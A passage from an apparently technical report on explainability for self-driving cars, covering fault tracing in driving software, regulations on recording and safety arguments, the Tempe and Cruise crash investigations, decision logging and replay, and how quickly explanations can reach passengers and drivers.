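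After a Waymo struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had already walked to the kerb. Before approving such a move, an agent needs to know where the injured person is, even if the cameras can't see them.

The companies have not published enough to show which requests are most common. All seven declined to tell Markey how often their staff help, though Waymo said its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. A request designed around those obstacles would suit few of today's interactions, so the design team has to redo its list of needs as the software improves.

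An operator's mistake can also have effects after the event. Motional treats plans its agents have reviewed, along with the vehicle's data, as possible training material. If a wrong answer like the one in Austin entered a training set, a developer might later have to find out why the car had learned to pass school buses.

### Tracing late braking to its cause

A developer usually starts with a symptom and has to find the stage that caused it. In a worse version of the running example, the pedestrian comes into view 30 m ahead, but the car keeps its speed for another 0.8 seconds and travels 11 m. If it then brakes at the original 4 m/s², it needs 24 m to stop but has only 19 m, so it would hit the pedestrian at about 23 km/h.

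The perception model may have missed the pedestrian during those 0.8 seconds. It may instead have detected them at once, while the prediction step forecast that they would stay beside the van. Or both stages may have worked, and the planner still kept the vehicle going. In all three cases, "braking for a pedestrian" would correctly explain the eventual braking, and a saliency map from the moment of braking could highlight the pedestrian, so the developer couldn't tell from either one what to repair.

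In a modular system, a record of what passed between the stages can tell the three apart. The developer looks at the 0.8 seconds before the braking, not at the braking itself:

| Fault | Object list | Predicted path | Planned trajectory | Correction that makes the car brake in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | No pedestrian | None | Keeps speed | Add the pedestrian to the object list |
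| Wrong prediction | Pedestrian | Stays beside the van | Keeps speed | Replace the predicted path with the real one |
| Poor plan | Pedestrian | Crosses the lane | Keeps speed | Change the planner |

The last column gives a counterfactual test, in which the developer corrects one stage's output, reruns every later stage and checks whether the car now brakes in time. Perception is a sensible place to start because an early error can hide a later one. If the object list was empty and adding the pedestrian still doesn't produce timely braking, a later stage also has a fault. If the planned trajectory slowed in time but the car did not, the fault is in the control software or the brakes.

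To make these corrections, someone has to establish the right output. A person can mark the pedestrian's position in the recording by hand, but must also decide when the sensors could first have detected the pedestrian. If the van hid the pedestrian for the whole 0.8 seconds, the perception model missed nothing, and the developer would instead need to ask whether the planner should have passed the van more slowly.

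With an end-to-end model, the developer has to alter the camera images instead, for example by moving the pedestrian further from the van, and see whether the braking comes earlier. This can show what the network responds to, but not necessarily which part of it failed. If a driving VLA's text first mentions the pedestrian 0.8 seconds late, that suggests a missed detection but doesn't prove it, because the trajectory may not depend on the text.

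A saliency map becomes more useful once the developer has traced the fault to perception. It might show that the edge of the van dominated the model's output when the pedestrian should have appeared. The developer can rely on this result only if the map has passed the fidelity tests for perception explanations.

### Five uses of explainability

Kuznietsov and colleagues sort the published methods into five uses. Applied to the late braking, they might work as follows:

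- Interpretable design makes part of the model's working readable from the start. A planner that had to output its predicted clearance with each trajectory would show whether it had overestimated the gap.
- An interpretable surrogate model could be a small decision tree fitted to the planner's outputs, which might suggest that the planner brakes only when a pedestrian is within a metre of the lane.
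- Interpretable monitoring checks the software in a form that people can follow. A monitor could report that lidar points beside the van did not belong to any detected object.
- Auxiliary explanations add information to the model's normal output. A saliency map supplied with each detection would be one example.
- Interpretable validation helps people judge whether a model is fit for use. A developer could vary the pedestrian's starting position in simulation and describe the conditions in which braking comes too late.

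Kuznietsov and colleagues also propose SafeX, a framework for combining such methods so that one system explains its decisions to users and helps keep its AI models safe. They found that an earlier framework by Atakishiyev and colleagues did not show how different explanation techniques would fit into it. In such a design, the monitor's report of unexplained lidar points could make the car slow down, be included in a request to an operator and be recorded in the developer's log. SafeX is a concept, so a company would still have to show that its monitor catches the faults that matter without stopping the car for every stray reflection.

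The monitor has to work while the car is moving, but most of the developer's tools do not. If a perception model runs ten times a second, a developer can test 36,000 altered versions of one image in an hour, while an operator who must answer within five seconds could wait for at most 50 versions. A developer can also work with raw numbers, or with two rival explanations that need another test to separate them, but an operator needs one question they can answer from what is on the screen. That question can only use values the software has already computed, so it can include what the software is uncertain about only if the software estimates its uncertainty while driving.

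## Meeting the needs of regulators and crash investigators

A developer who wants to know why a car braked late can open the logs and rerun the software. Regulators and crash investigators work outside the company, so they depend on what the law requires it to keep and what it hands over. The common call for vehicles to be "explainable" to them covers three demands, any one of which a company can meet without meeting the other two: a record of what happened, an argument that the system is safe, and a reason for a particular decision.

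For the braking beside the van, a record would show when the pedestrian entered the object list, when the planner chose to brake and when the brakes responded. An argument for safety would have to establish, for every street with parked vans, how soon the perception model detects people who step out, how often it misses them and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers call this a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reason for the decision would identify what caused this braking, such as a predicted path that crossed the lane. The law rarely requires such a reason, although it is the only one of the three that explains what the model did.

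### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum held two votes on identical requirements because its members do not all belong to the same treaty. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer can sell a vehicle produced in one member country in all the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide this mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the two sets of rules as UN Regulation No. 185 (1958) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (1998).

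Accounts differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave roughly one month, while an official of the responsible working party told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. January is more likely for Regulation No. 185, because members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object. The United States is in the 1998 agreement, which is looser. According to *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) from NHTSA, the US federal road safety regulator, a country in that agreement should start the process of adopting some or all of the text into its own law, but it can give notice that it is unable to. The global text binds no American manufacturer until NHTSA writes its own rule.

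WAM lists what the rules require: an audited safety management system, credible testing, evidence of no unreasonable risk, and monitoring once the vehicles are on the road. The driving must be at least as good as a competent human driver's. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. None of these requirements includes explaining individual decisions, so a manufacturer could in principle gain approval for an end-to-end model that nobody can interpret. In practice, it would have to persuade an authority that good test results will carry over to new streets. Explanations could help with this if the manufacturer has measured their fidelity.

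The rules also require a record, kept by a "data storage system for automated driving". GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of data. The vehicle stores time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, or falling back to a safe stop. Around a trigger such as a collision, it also stores continuous measurements, including the vehicle's motion and sensor data. IGARR's *United Nations new regulation for emergency lane keeping system* (2025) says the guidance covers decision-making data as well as perception and control.

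The image requirement came late in the drafting. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April proposal to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The working group accepted the proposal, according to a May status report from GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Delegates amended the recording specifications again in June, so manufacturers will need to check the adopted regulation for the exact interval.

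How investigators access the data matters as much as what it contains. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make the data retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, so investigators would not need the manufacturer's own tools to read it. Suppliers worry about the volume of data, and *Shaping the standard* (2026), from the European suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that retaining non-essential data would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle designs.

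The event data recorder, the crash recorder fitted to conventional cars, is no substitute because the version of the rules on EUR-Lex leaves out the vehicle's location and the date and time of the event. Without a time, an investigator can't match the recorder's data to traffic camera footage or a log of messages from a remote operator.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In 2022 the EU adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules require a record and a safety argument, with tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. According to the recitals, the European Commission planned to add requirements by July 2024 for vehicles built in unlimited numbers. For automated lane keeping, where a person must be ready to take over, the recitals refer to UN Regulation No. 157.

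Regulation No. 157 allows a record to contain little detail. Its recorder notes events such as activation, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. It must also make the software version identifiable. The time stamps need only be accurate to within one second, which is longer than the entire 0.8-second fault in the late-braking example.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Instead, the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Article 86 of the Act creates a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but only for certain uses on a separate list, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A passenger or an injured pedestrian can't use it to find out why a car braked or failed to brake.

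In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answerable for how the vehicle drives. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, explains that if the stored data confirms that the software was in control, liability falls on the entity and not on the person in the driving seat. Deciding liability this way requires a single reliable time stamp but no explanation of the model's reasons.

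The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. They will want to know why the vehicle acted as it did. The Act lets them demand information, but it does not require companies to build models whose decisions anyone can explain.

### The United States and China

American federal law has mainly required companies to report crashes. The version of NHTSA's Standing General Order that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days to report a serious crash involving an automated driving system and let them report many less serious ones monthly. The form includes a narrative, which the company writes in its own words after the crash. An agency can use these narratives to spot patterns and decide what to investigate, but it has to request the underlying data separately.

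California requires a better record. Under its Vehicle Code, a separate mechanism must capture sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the company must keep the data for three years. Companies that test in the state must also report collisions within ten days. Thirty seconds is more than enough for the braking example, which lasts under five. But investigators also need the software version and the object list to see how the perception model processed the scene, because sensor data only shows what was in the street.

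China's mandatory standard for recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. A planned broader safety standard will build on the UN text and add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reported in June that drafting was complete and approval was under way. Both articles describe safety requirements and better user training, but neither mentions a duty to explain decisions.

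### Two voluntary standards

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest to requiring a system to explain its actions. It sets separate levels, from 0 to 5, for audiences such as users, the public, certifiers and accident investigators. At level 3 for users, a person can ask the system why it just did something and get an immediate answer. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in another situation. The levels for investigators mainly concern recording. A company chooses which level to aim for, and a system could meet level 3 for users by giving passengers prompt explanations with poor fidelity.

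ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It calls for an argument that the AI components are safe, supported by evidence about their requirements, training data, testing and performance in use. Explainability can contribute to that argument, but a manufacturer may support it by other means.

| Rule or standard | Record | Argument for safety | Reason for one decision |
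|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, for the vehicle's driving | Only through future vehicle rules | Only through future vehicle rules | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, with details left to regulations | Yes | No, though inspectors may look for one |
| NHTSA Standing General Order | Crash reports | No | No, only the company's narrative |
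| California's recorder and collision rules | Yes | Not in these rules | No |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | Yes | No | No |
| IEEE 7001 (voluntary) | Yes, at the levels for investigators | Information for certifiers | Yes, from level 3 for users |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Evidence from use | Yes | No |

### Tempe, 2018: what investigators could learn from the log

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the software's data. Uber supplied the data and, at investigators' request, a playback of the sensor and motion information.

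| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Detected her by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | Treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | Began a new tracking history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between static and along the next lane | Kept going |
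| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | Began a new tracking history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Recognised an emergency, held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The software detected the woman and tracked her for 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It treated any object classed as "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

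Investigators needed both the log and Uber's account of the design to work this out. The log recorded the sequence of classifications and predictions, which showed that the classification had changed several times in five seconds. Those values would have been puzzling without Uber's explanation that each new classification erased the history.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds also indicates that the one-second pause did less harm than the wrong predictions before it. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 50 m away at 72 km/h. Braking at a steady 4 m/s², as in the van example, would have stopped it in time. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 m away, and stopping would have taken more than 8 m/s², beyond the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed the software to use. Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up. Even if the software had braked at once within both limits, the SUV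 would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 56 km/h, compared with the actual 63 km/h.

The NTSB's timeline lists the classifier's outputs but not why they changed between vehicle, other and bicycle. Replaying the classifier on the stored sensor data, along with using an explainer of known fidelity, might have helped. Because of a slight communication delay, investigators also could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had already begun when the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

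Raw video could also have misled them. The woman becomes visible in the forward-facing recordings only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who went to the site at the same hour found that a person could see considerably more than the video suggested.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its risk assessment, among the contributing factors. Investigators could recover much of the reason for the software's actions from Uber's detailed record, but Uber lacked an adequate argument for testing software with these known limits on a public road at night, with a single operator as the main safeguard.

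### San Francisco, 2023: the facts that Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, identified a clear reason for the second movement from ordinary logs and video. It found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car followed its routine for a minor crash and tried to get out of the traffic.

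Regulators, however, had trouble learning that the second movement had happened at all. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video Cruise showed it the next day ended at the first stop. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing what happened, that poor internet connections had disrupted playback at some meetings, and that nobody pointed out the dragging. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

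Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. A more interpretable model would not have prevented this, because Cruise staff already knew about the dragging. It would have helped if the company had been required to hand over the complete recording, in a form the regulator could play without the company, and a written list of every movement the vehicle made until it finally stopped. British law has since gone some way towards this by making it a crime to withhold or falsify certain safety information about an automated vehicle.

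### When the model is end-to-end

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe timeline because Uber's software passed named objects from one stage to the next. If Uber had used an end-to-end model, they might have had only the camera images, the lidar points and the chosen trajectory, with no record that the software had classified the woman as a vehicle.

No published crash investigation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reconstructed a decision by an end-to-end model in comparable detail. In the nearest large case, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) had run red lights and entered opposing lanes. Tesla describes the software as end-to-end, but a driver must supervise it, so the cars fall outside the definition of an autonomous vehicle. Such an investigation can also proceed by counting violations, without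 establishing why the network made any one of them. In the Austin school-bus case, a Waymo moved off after a remote agent answered a question wrongly, so its decision depended at least partly on a person.

A manufacturer can prepare for such an investigation by training the network to output detected objects and their predicted paths alongside the trajectory. This would give investigators something like the Tempe timeline, but investigators would still have to check that the trajectory depended on these outputs.

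### What to store for each decision

A planner makes a decision every time it computes a new trajectory, perhaps ten times a second. The decision to keep going needs a record as much as the decision to brake. In Tempe, the decisions that mattered most were the ones that left the speed unchanged. This specification goes further than the laws above require, and uses the van example with illustrative times:

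| What to store | In the example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera images, lidar points, the car's speed and route, any message from a remote operator | To run the software again on the same evidence |
| Model version | An identifier for the exact learned numbers, code, settings and map | To be sure of replaying the software that was driving |
| Intermediate outputs | Pedestrian, with confidence, position, velocity, tracking history and predicted path | To find the stage that went wrong |
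| Chosen trajectory | Brake at 4 m/s² and stay in lane, plus the rejected path round the pedestrian and its score | To compare the plan with the movement and answer "why not?" |
| Explanation | "Braking for a pedestrian", the method that produced it and who received it | To establish what people were told and test whether it was right |
| Time stamps | Image at 0 ms, object list at 70 ms, trajectory at 130 ms, brakes responding at 250 ms | To put causes before effects |

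All the time stamps should come from one clock, or from clocks whose differences the vehicle records. Recording only the time of the sensor reading is not enough, because a correct detection that reaches the planner too late would then look like a bad plan. In Tempe, separate times for the slowdown command and the brakes' response might have settled whether the car had begun to slow before the operator intervened.

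If the vehicle showed or spoke no explanation, the record should say so. A driving VLA that writes reasoning only when needed will leave many decisions without text, and nobody should be able to add an explanation later and present it as original. If the model picks its output partly at random, the record should also include the random seed, the number that allows those choices to be reproduced.

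Storage is the main objection, and the inputs take up almost all of the space. Eight cameras that each take ten 2-megapixel colour images a second produce about 480 MB of uncompressed data per second, or 1.7 terabytes an hour. A list of 100 objects at 100 bytes each, stored at the same rate, takes 360 MB an hour. A vehicle can therefore keep the small items for every decision and hold the raw inputs in a temporary buffer, saving them permanently only around a trigger. Compressing the images saves more space but may change how the network responds to them, so a manufacturer that does this should check on test recordings that the replay still gives the same outputs.

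The triggers should include hard braking, near misses and requests for help, since a collision sensor alone would miss most of the useful events. Recording should continue until the vehicle's final stop, because stopping a fixed few seconds after the first impact could cut off a second movement like the one in San Francisco. The vehicle should also digitally sign each file when saving it, so that an outsider can detect later changes.

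### Why a replay is stronger evidence than a later explanation

In a replay, an investigator loads the stored model version, feeds it the stored inputs and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. If they match, the investigator has reproduced the decision and can run a developer's counterfactual tests on the model. Another expert can repeat every step to check the first investigator's work for mistakes.

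A replay shows that the same inputs lead to the same decision, but the investigator still has to find out which input mattered. It also becomes less reliable once the software makes a different decision that would have changed the car's motion. If the replayed software brakes a second earlier, the later recorded images no longer show what the cameras would have seen, and the investigator needs a simulation to work out whether the car would have stopped in time.

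Text generated after the crash lacks that connection to the decision. The Tempe SUV slowed from 44.7 to 40.5 mph (72 to 65 km/h) before the alert sounded. According to the NTSB, it was slowing for a right turn on its planned route. The log contained the plan for that turn, generated 3.6 seconds before impact. A language model given only the video and the recorded speeds could say that the SUV was slowing for a cyclist, and that explanation would fit all the evidence it was given.

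Stated reasoning that the vehicle stored before it acted is better evidence than an explanation requested from the driving model after a crash. The later explanation comes from a new computation, run on a new input by a model that may have changed since the crash. The prompt may also reveal that somebody was hurt, and a company could ask several times and keep the answer that suited it. Nobody could have shaped the stored reasoning to fit the outcome, but an investigator should still treat it as a claim to test by replay.

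## Setting the time limit for an explanation

A passenger whose car has just braked wants to know why within seconds, while an investigator can spend weeks studying a replay. An explanation arrives in time if the person can still use it after understanding it. This depends on three lengths of time.

Three processes affect the time limit for an explanation. The fastest is the control cycle, in which the car computes a new trajectory, often ten times a second. The second is generating the explanation, which can take almost no time if the software picks a stored phrase, or several seconds if a large model writes one. The slowest is usually comprehension, in which the person notices the message, hears or reads it and works out what it means. A voice needs four seconds to say a ten-word sentence, and in that time a planner running ten times a second computes 40 trajectories. If the car brakes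 for a pedestrian who steps back onto the pavement after two seconds, it may be accelerating while the voice is still explaining why it braked.

A designer can put the clocks together in a time budget:

detection + generation + delivery + understanding ≤ time available

- Detection lasts until the software has the facts that the message will report. For a message about braking, this includes the planner's choice to brake.
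- Generation lasts until the message is ready.
- Delivery is the time it takes to speak the message or show it.
- Understanding is whatever time the person still needs after that.

The time limit for an explanation depends on its purpose. A warning that prepares a passenger for braking has to finish before the braking starts, while an answer to a curious passenger can come at any point before they lose interest or get out.

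### Why a full sentence cannot come before the braking

Suppose the pedestrian by the van steps out 40 m ahead, 10 m farther away than in the original example. If the car kept going at 50 km/h, it would reach them in 2.9 seconds. At 150 words a minute, the ten-word explanation "Slowing for a pedestrian stepping out from behind the van" takes four seconds to say, so the car would reach the pedestrian before the explanation ended, at about the word "behind".

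The real limit is tighter, because the car needs 24 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s². That leaves 16 m, so it has to start braking within 1.1 seconds. The table is based on the assumptions that the planner selects braking after 0.13 seconds, that the messages are stored phrases that take no time to generate, and that the passenger needs half a second to understand any of them.

| Message | Delivery | Total | Understood before braking must start (1.1 s)? | Understood before the car would reach the pedestrian (2.9 s)? |
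|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone or icon | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | Yes | Yes |
| "Braking for a pedestrian" | 1.6 s | 2.2 s | No | Yes |
| The ten-word sentence | 4.0 s | 4.6 s | No | No |

With the pedestrian at the original 30 m, the car has only 0.4 seconds before it must brake, so even the tone comes too late. The car should also brake as soon as it can, rather than use spare distance to give a message first. So in practice, a tone or icon accompanies the braking. A tone signals only that something has happened, while a pedestrian icon also gives the reason if the passenger is looking at the screen.

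The car can start saying "Braking for a pedestrian" as it begins to brake and finish while it is still travelling at about 27 km/h. The ten-word sentence would end half a second after the car had stopped, so the car may as well say it after stopping, when the passenger is likely to wonder why they are waiting.

### Explaining before or after a manoeuvre

People tend to prefer hearing the reason in advance. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 32 people in a driving simulator at the University of Michigan, a stationary Nissan saloon surrounded by screens. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and the simulated car did all the driving. In one drive, a voice explained each unexpected manoeuvre seven seconds before it happened. In another, the explanation came within a second afterwards. A third had no explanations, and in the fourth the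 car explained its plan and then asked for permission.

Participants reported significantly more trust when the explanation came before the car acted than in each of the other three drives. The timing made no significant difference to anxiety or mental workload. When Du and colleagues averaged the "before" and "after" drives, trust was no higher than with no explanation. They suggest that earlier studies disagreed because of timing, since those that found more trust had explained in advance. Körber and colleagues (2018), who gave the reason after asking the driver to take over, found that drivers understood the system better but did not trust it significantly more.

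The paper lists different events for each drive, so the timing may not be the only cause. For example, a truck stopped abruptly in the "after" drive, while an oversized vehicle blocked the road in the "before" drive. The study also tested only one lead time, seven seconds.

The car can't announce its response to the pedestrian by the van seven seconds ahead, because at 50 km/h it travels 97 m in that time and it can't see the pedestrian until they are 30 or 40 m away. Seven seconds is also slightly longer than the six or so seconds that a model such as Alpamayo-R1 plans ahead. Announcements this early suit changes of route, roadworks and blocked lanes, which the car can know about from a map or see from a distance. Even then, the car may announce a lane change and have to abandon it because another driver moves into the gap.

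*Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles* (Atakishiyev, 2024) reports the same preference in a survey of 20 people, all of whom chose to have an explanation before a manoeuvre rather than after it. The online questionnaire, which they answered after judging explanations of five driving scenes, had no option such as "it depends". The result shows what people would like if the car could always give notice.

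More recent work has asked whether the car needs to speak at the time of the event at all. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in the virtual front passenger seat of a fully automated car. Everyone experienced two policies. Under one, a voice commented on each event as soon as it began. Under the other, the researchers had decided beforehand whether the voice would speak at once, wait 20 seconds or say nothing, depending on the event and on whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. Participants rated each event on seven-point scales:

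| Event and passenger's activity | Second policy | Appropriateness, immediate / second policy | Interruption, immediate / second policy | Usefulness, immediate / second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Emergency vehicle, using phone on and off | Immediate | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time, using phone on and off | 20 s delay | 4.17 / 5.20 | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
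| Blocked drop-off, watching a video | 20 s delay | 4.05 / 5.00 | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |

Delaying the messages by 20 seconds made them less disruptive and more appropriate, with no significant loss of usefulness. Silence about the pedestrian was also less intrusive, but participants felt the absence of a message. Some wanted confirmation that the car had detected the event, and several said a brief acknowledgement would be enough. People who initially trusted autonomous vehicles less were also less favourable to delay and silence, so it makes sense to let riders choose more or fewer messages.

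In the emergency-vehicle row, both policies played the same message at the same moment, yet the interruption scores differed by more than half a point, so other differences of that size deserve caution. The participants who met the pedestrian were watching the road. The passenger in the running example, whom the study didn't test, feels the braking but can't see its cause, and so has more reason to want a message.

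Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, compared explanations that stayed on a windscreen display throughout the drive with ones that appeared only in risky situations. They ran the comparison in a laboratory and on real roads. According to Atakishiyev, people preferred explanations limited to risky situations.

These studies support announcing a manoeuvre in advance when the car can foresee it, and acknowledging a sudden one briefly before adding detail later. Seven and 20 seconds each worked in one experiment, but no study here compared several delays for the same event, and nobody has shown that these values are the best.

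### When a person has to take over

At Level 3, the car may ask the person in the driving seat to resume control, and that person then has the same few seconds to take in an explanation and to take over. Atakishiyev cites an experiment by Huang and Pitts in which people reacted faster with four seconds' notice than with seven, but took over less well. A quick reaction is therefore a poor measure of whether someone had enough time to understand what was happening on the road.

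UN Regulation No. 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, sets a longer interval. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must begin a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as slowing to a stop in its lane, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. At 50 km/h the car covers 139 m in that time. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once.

The driver has to use that time to put down a phone, look at the road, find the hazard and take the wheel. A ten-word explanation would take four of the ten seconds, which is all the notice drivers had in Huang and Pitts's shorter condition. The request should come first, in a word or two, followed by at most a short pointer such as "lane closed ahead". The rest of the explanation can go on a display or wait until the driver has settled. This limit doesn't apply to robotaxi passengers.

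### Why control must not wait for an explanation

A late message leaves a passenger puzzled, but a late control command can cause a crash. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the stopping distance of a car whose commands are late:

stopping distance = v² / 2a + vL

Here *v* is the speed, *a* the deceleration and *L* the delay between sensing and acting. In the running example, a delay of 0.15 seconds adds 2.1 m to the car's 24 m braking distance. If the car waited for the whole ten-word sentence before braking, it would need another 56 m.

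Weng and Yun also measured how delay affected an end-to-end model in the CARLA simulator. The model used the car's speed and images from one camera to produce steering, throttle and brake commands. They delayed each new command by up to 200 ms and ran each configuration 12 times, over four routes with three levels of traffic.

With up to 100 ms of added delay, the car finished at least 11 of the 12 runs and collided in at most three. Results worsened sharply at about 150 ms. With full-size images, the number of runs with a collision rose from one at 100 ms to seven at 150 ms, and average lane crossings rose from about 10 to 67 per route. At 200 ms, the car collided in at least ten of the 12 runs in every configuration and finished at most one.

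An extra 2 m of stopping distance seems too little to explain such a change. The jump in lane crossings suggests the car was steering based on a position it had already left and then correcting too late.

Weng and Yun's experiment can't separate the effect of old commands from that of infrequent ones, because for delays above 50 ms they also lengthened the interval between commands to match. The car received 20 commands a second at delays of 0 and 50 ms, but about seven at 150 ms. An explainer would cause both problems if it slowed the whole network, but only the delay if it just held back finished commands.

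150 ms is not a general safety limit. The network had no collisions in 12 runs when it used the 150 ms setting only near traffic lights and the 100 ms setting elsewhere. A network trained to allow for its own delay might tolerate a longer one, while faster roads might require a shorter limit. A company has to find the limit for its own vehicle with the explanation software running.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) shows the same problem on a much longer time scale. It had four general-purpose AI models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course of cones in a car park. A model could request camera images and then set the steering, the speed and how long the command should last. The car kept following the current command while the model worked out the next one, and braked if the command ran out. The models also wrote a short reason for each command.

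OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 4.9 seconds from its previous request or command to its next driving command. The car moved a median of about 4 m between the camera taking the last image the model had seen and the car accepting the command. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 68 m in 4.9 seconds. Astra was the only model to finish the course. It succeeded on its second attempt, taking 4 minutes 44 seconds to reach the finishing zone. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a person would need well under a minute.

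Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 took a median of 22.2 seconds and often left the car standing while it reasoned. Stopping added to the delay, because the steering took about twice as long to respond from rest as on the move. On its third attempt, Fable commanded a gentle right turn 20 seconds after its last image. The turn was far too wide, and the safety driver had to brake.

These delays do not predict those of a driving VLA. The models probably had no training in driving. They ran through ordinary coding applications on a laptop connected to a phone hotspot, and each had one trial of up to three attempts. The car was limited to 3.5 m/s (13 km/h). Misread cones caused many of the failures, and Ramabadran and colleagues did not measure how much of each delay came from writing the reason. The trial does represent a control loop in which a moving car has to wait for a model's output.

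The remedy is to keep the explanation out of that loop. The planner sends its trajectory to the controls first, then passes a copy of the relevant values to the explainer. The explainer runs on separate hardware or at a lower priority, and the car discards any message that is no longer true by the time it is ready. A driving VLA that writes its reasoning before its trajectory can't work this way without changes to the model. It needs a strict limit on text length and a way to produce a trajectory when the text is unfinished.

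### Time limits by audience

Atakishiyev proposes four time scales for explanations: milliseconds for immediate feedback, seconds for what the car has perceived, seconds to minutes for its behaviour, and minutes to years for analysis after a trip. These are his own judgement, and the shortest can only apply to the software, since nobody can understand a message in milliseconds. The limits below are grouped by audience and situation instead. A team should treat any limit based on a design judgement as a starting value for its own trials.

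| Audience and situation | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger, manoeuvre the car can foresee | About 7 seconds before it | Evidence: one simulator study by Du and colleagues, with no other lead time tested |
| Passenger, sudden braking | Tone or icon as the braking starts, short reason within about 2 seconds, detail after the stop | Design judgement, from the time budget |
| Passenger busy with a phone, no urgency | Within about 20 seconds, preferably at a pause | Evidence: one virtual-reality study by Hamid and colleagues, with no other delay tested |
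| Passenger who asks a question | Answer starts within 1 or 2 seconds | Design judgement |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | Before they commit to entering the car's path | Design judgement |
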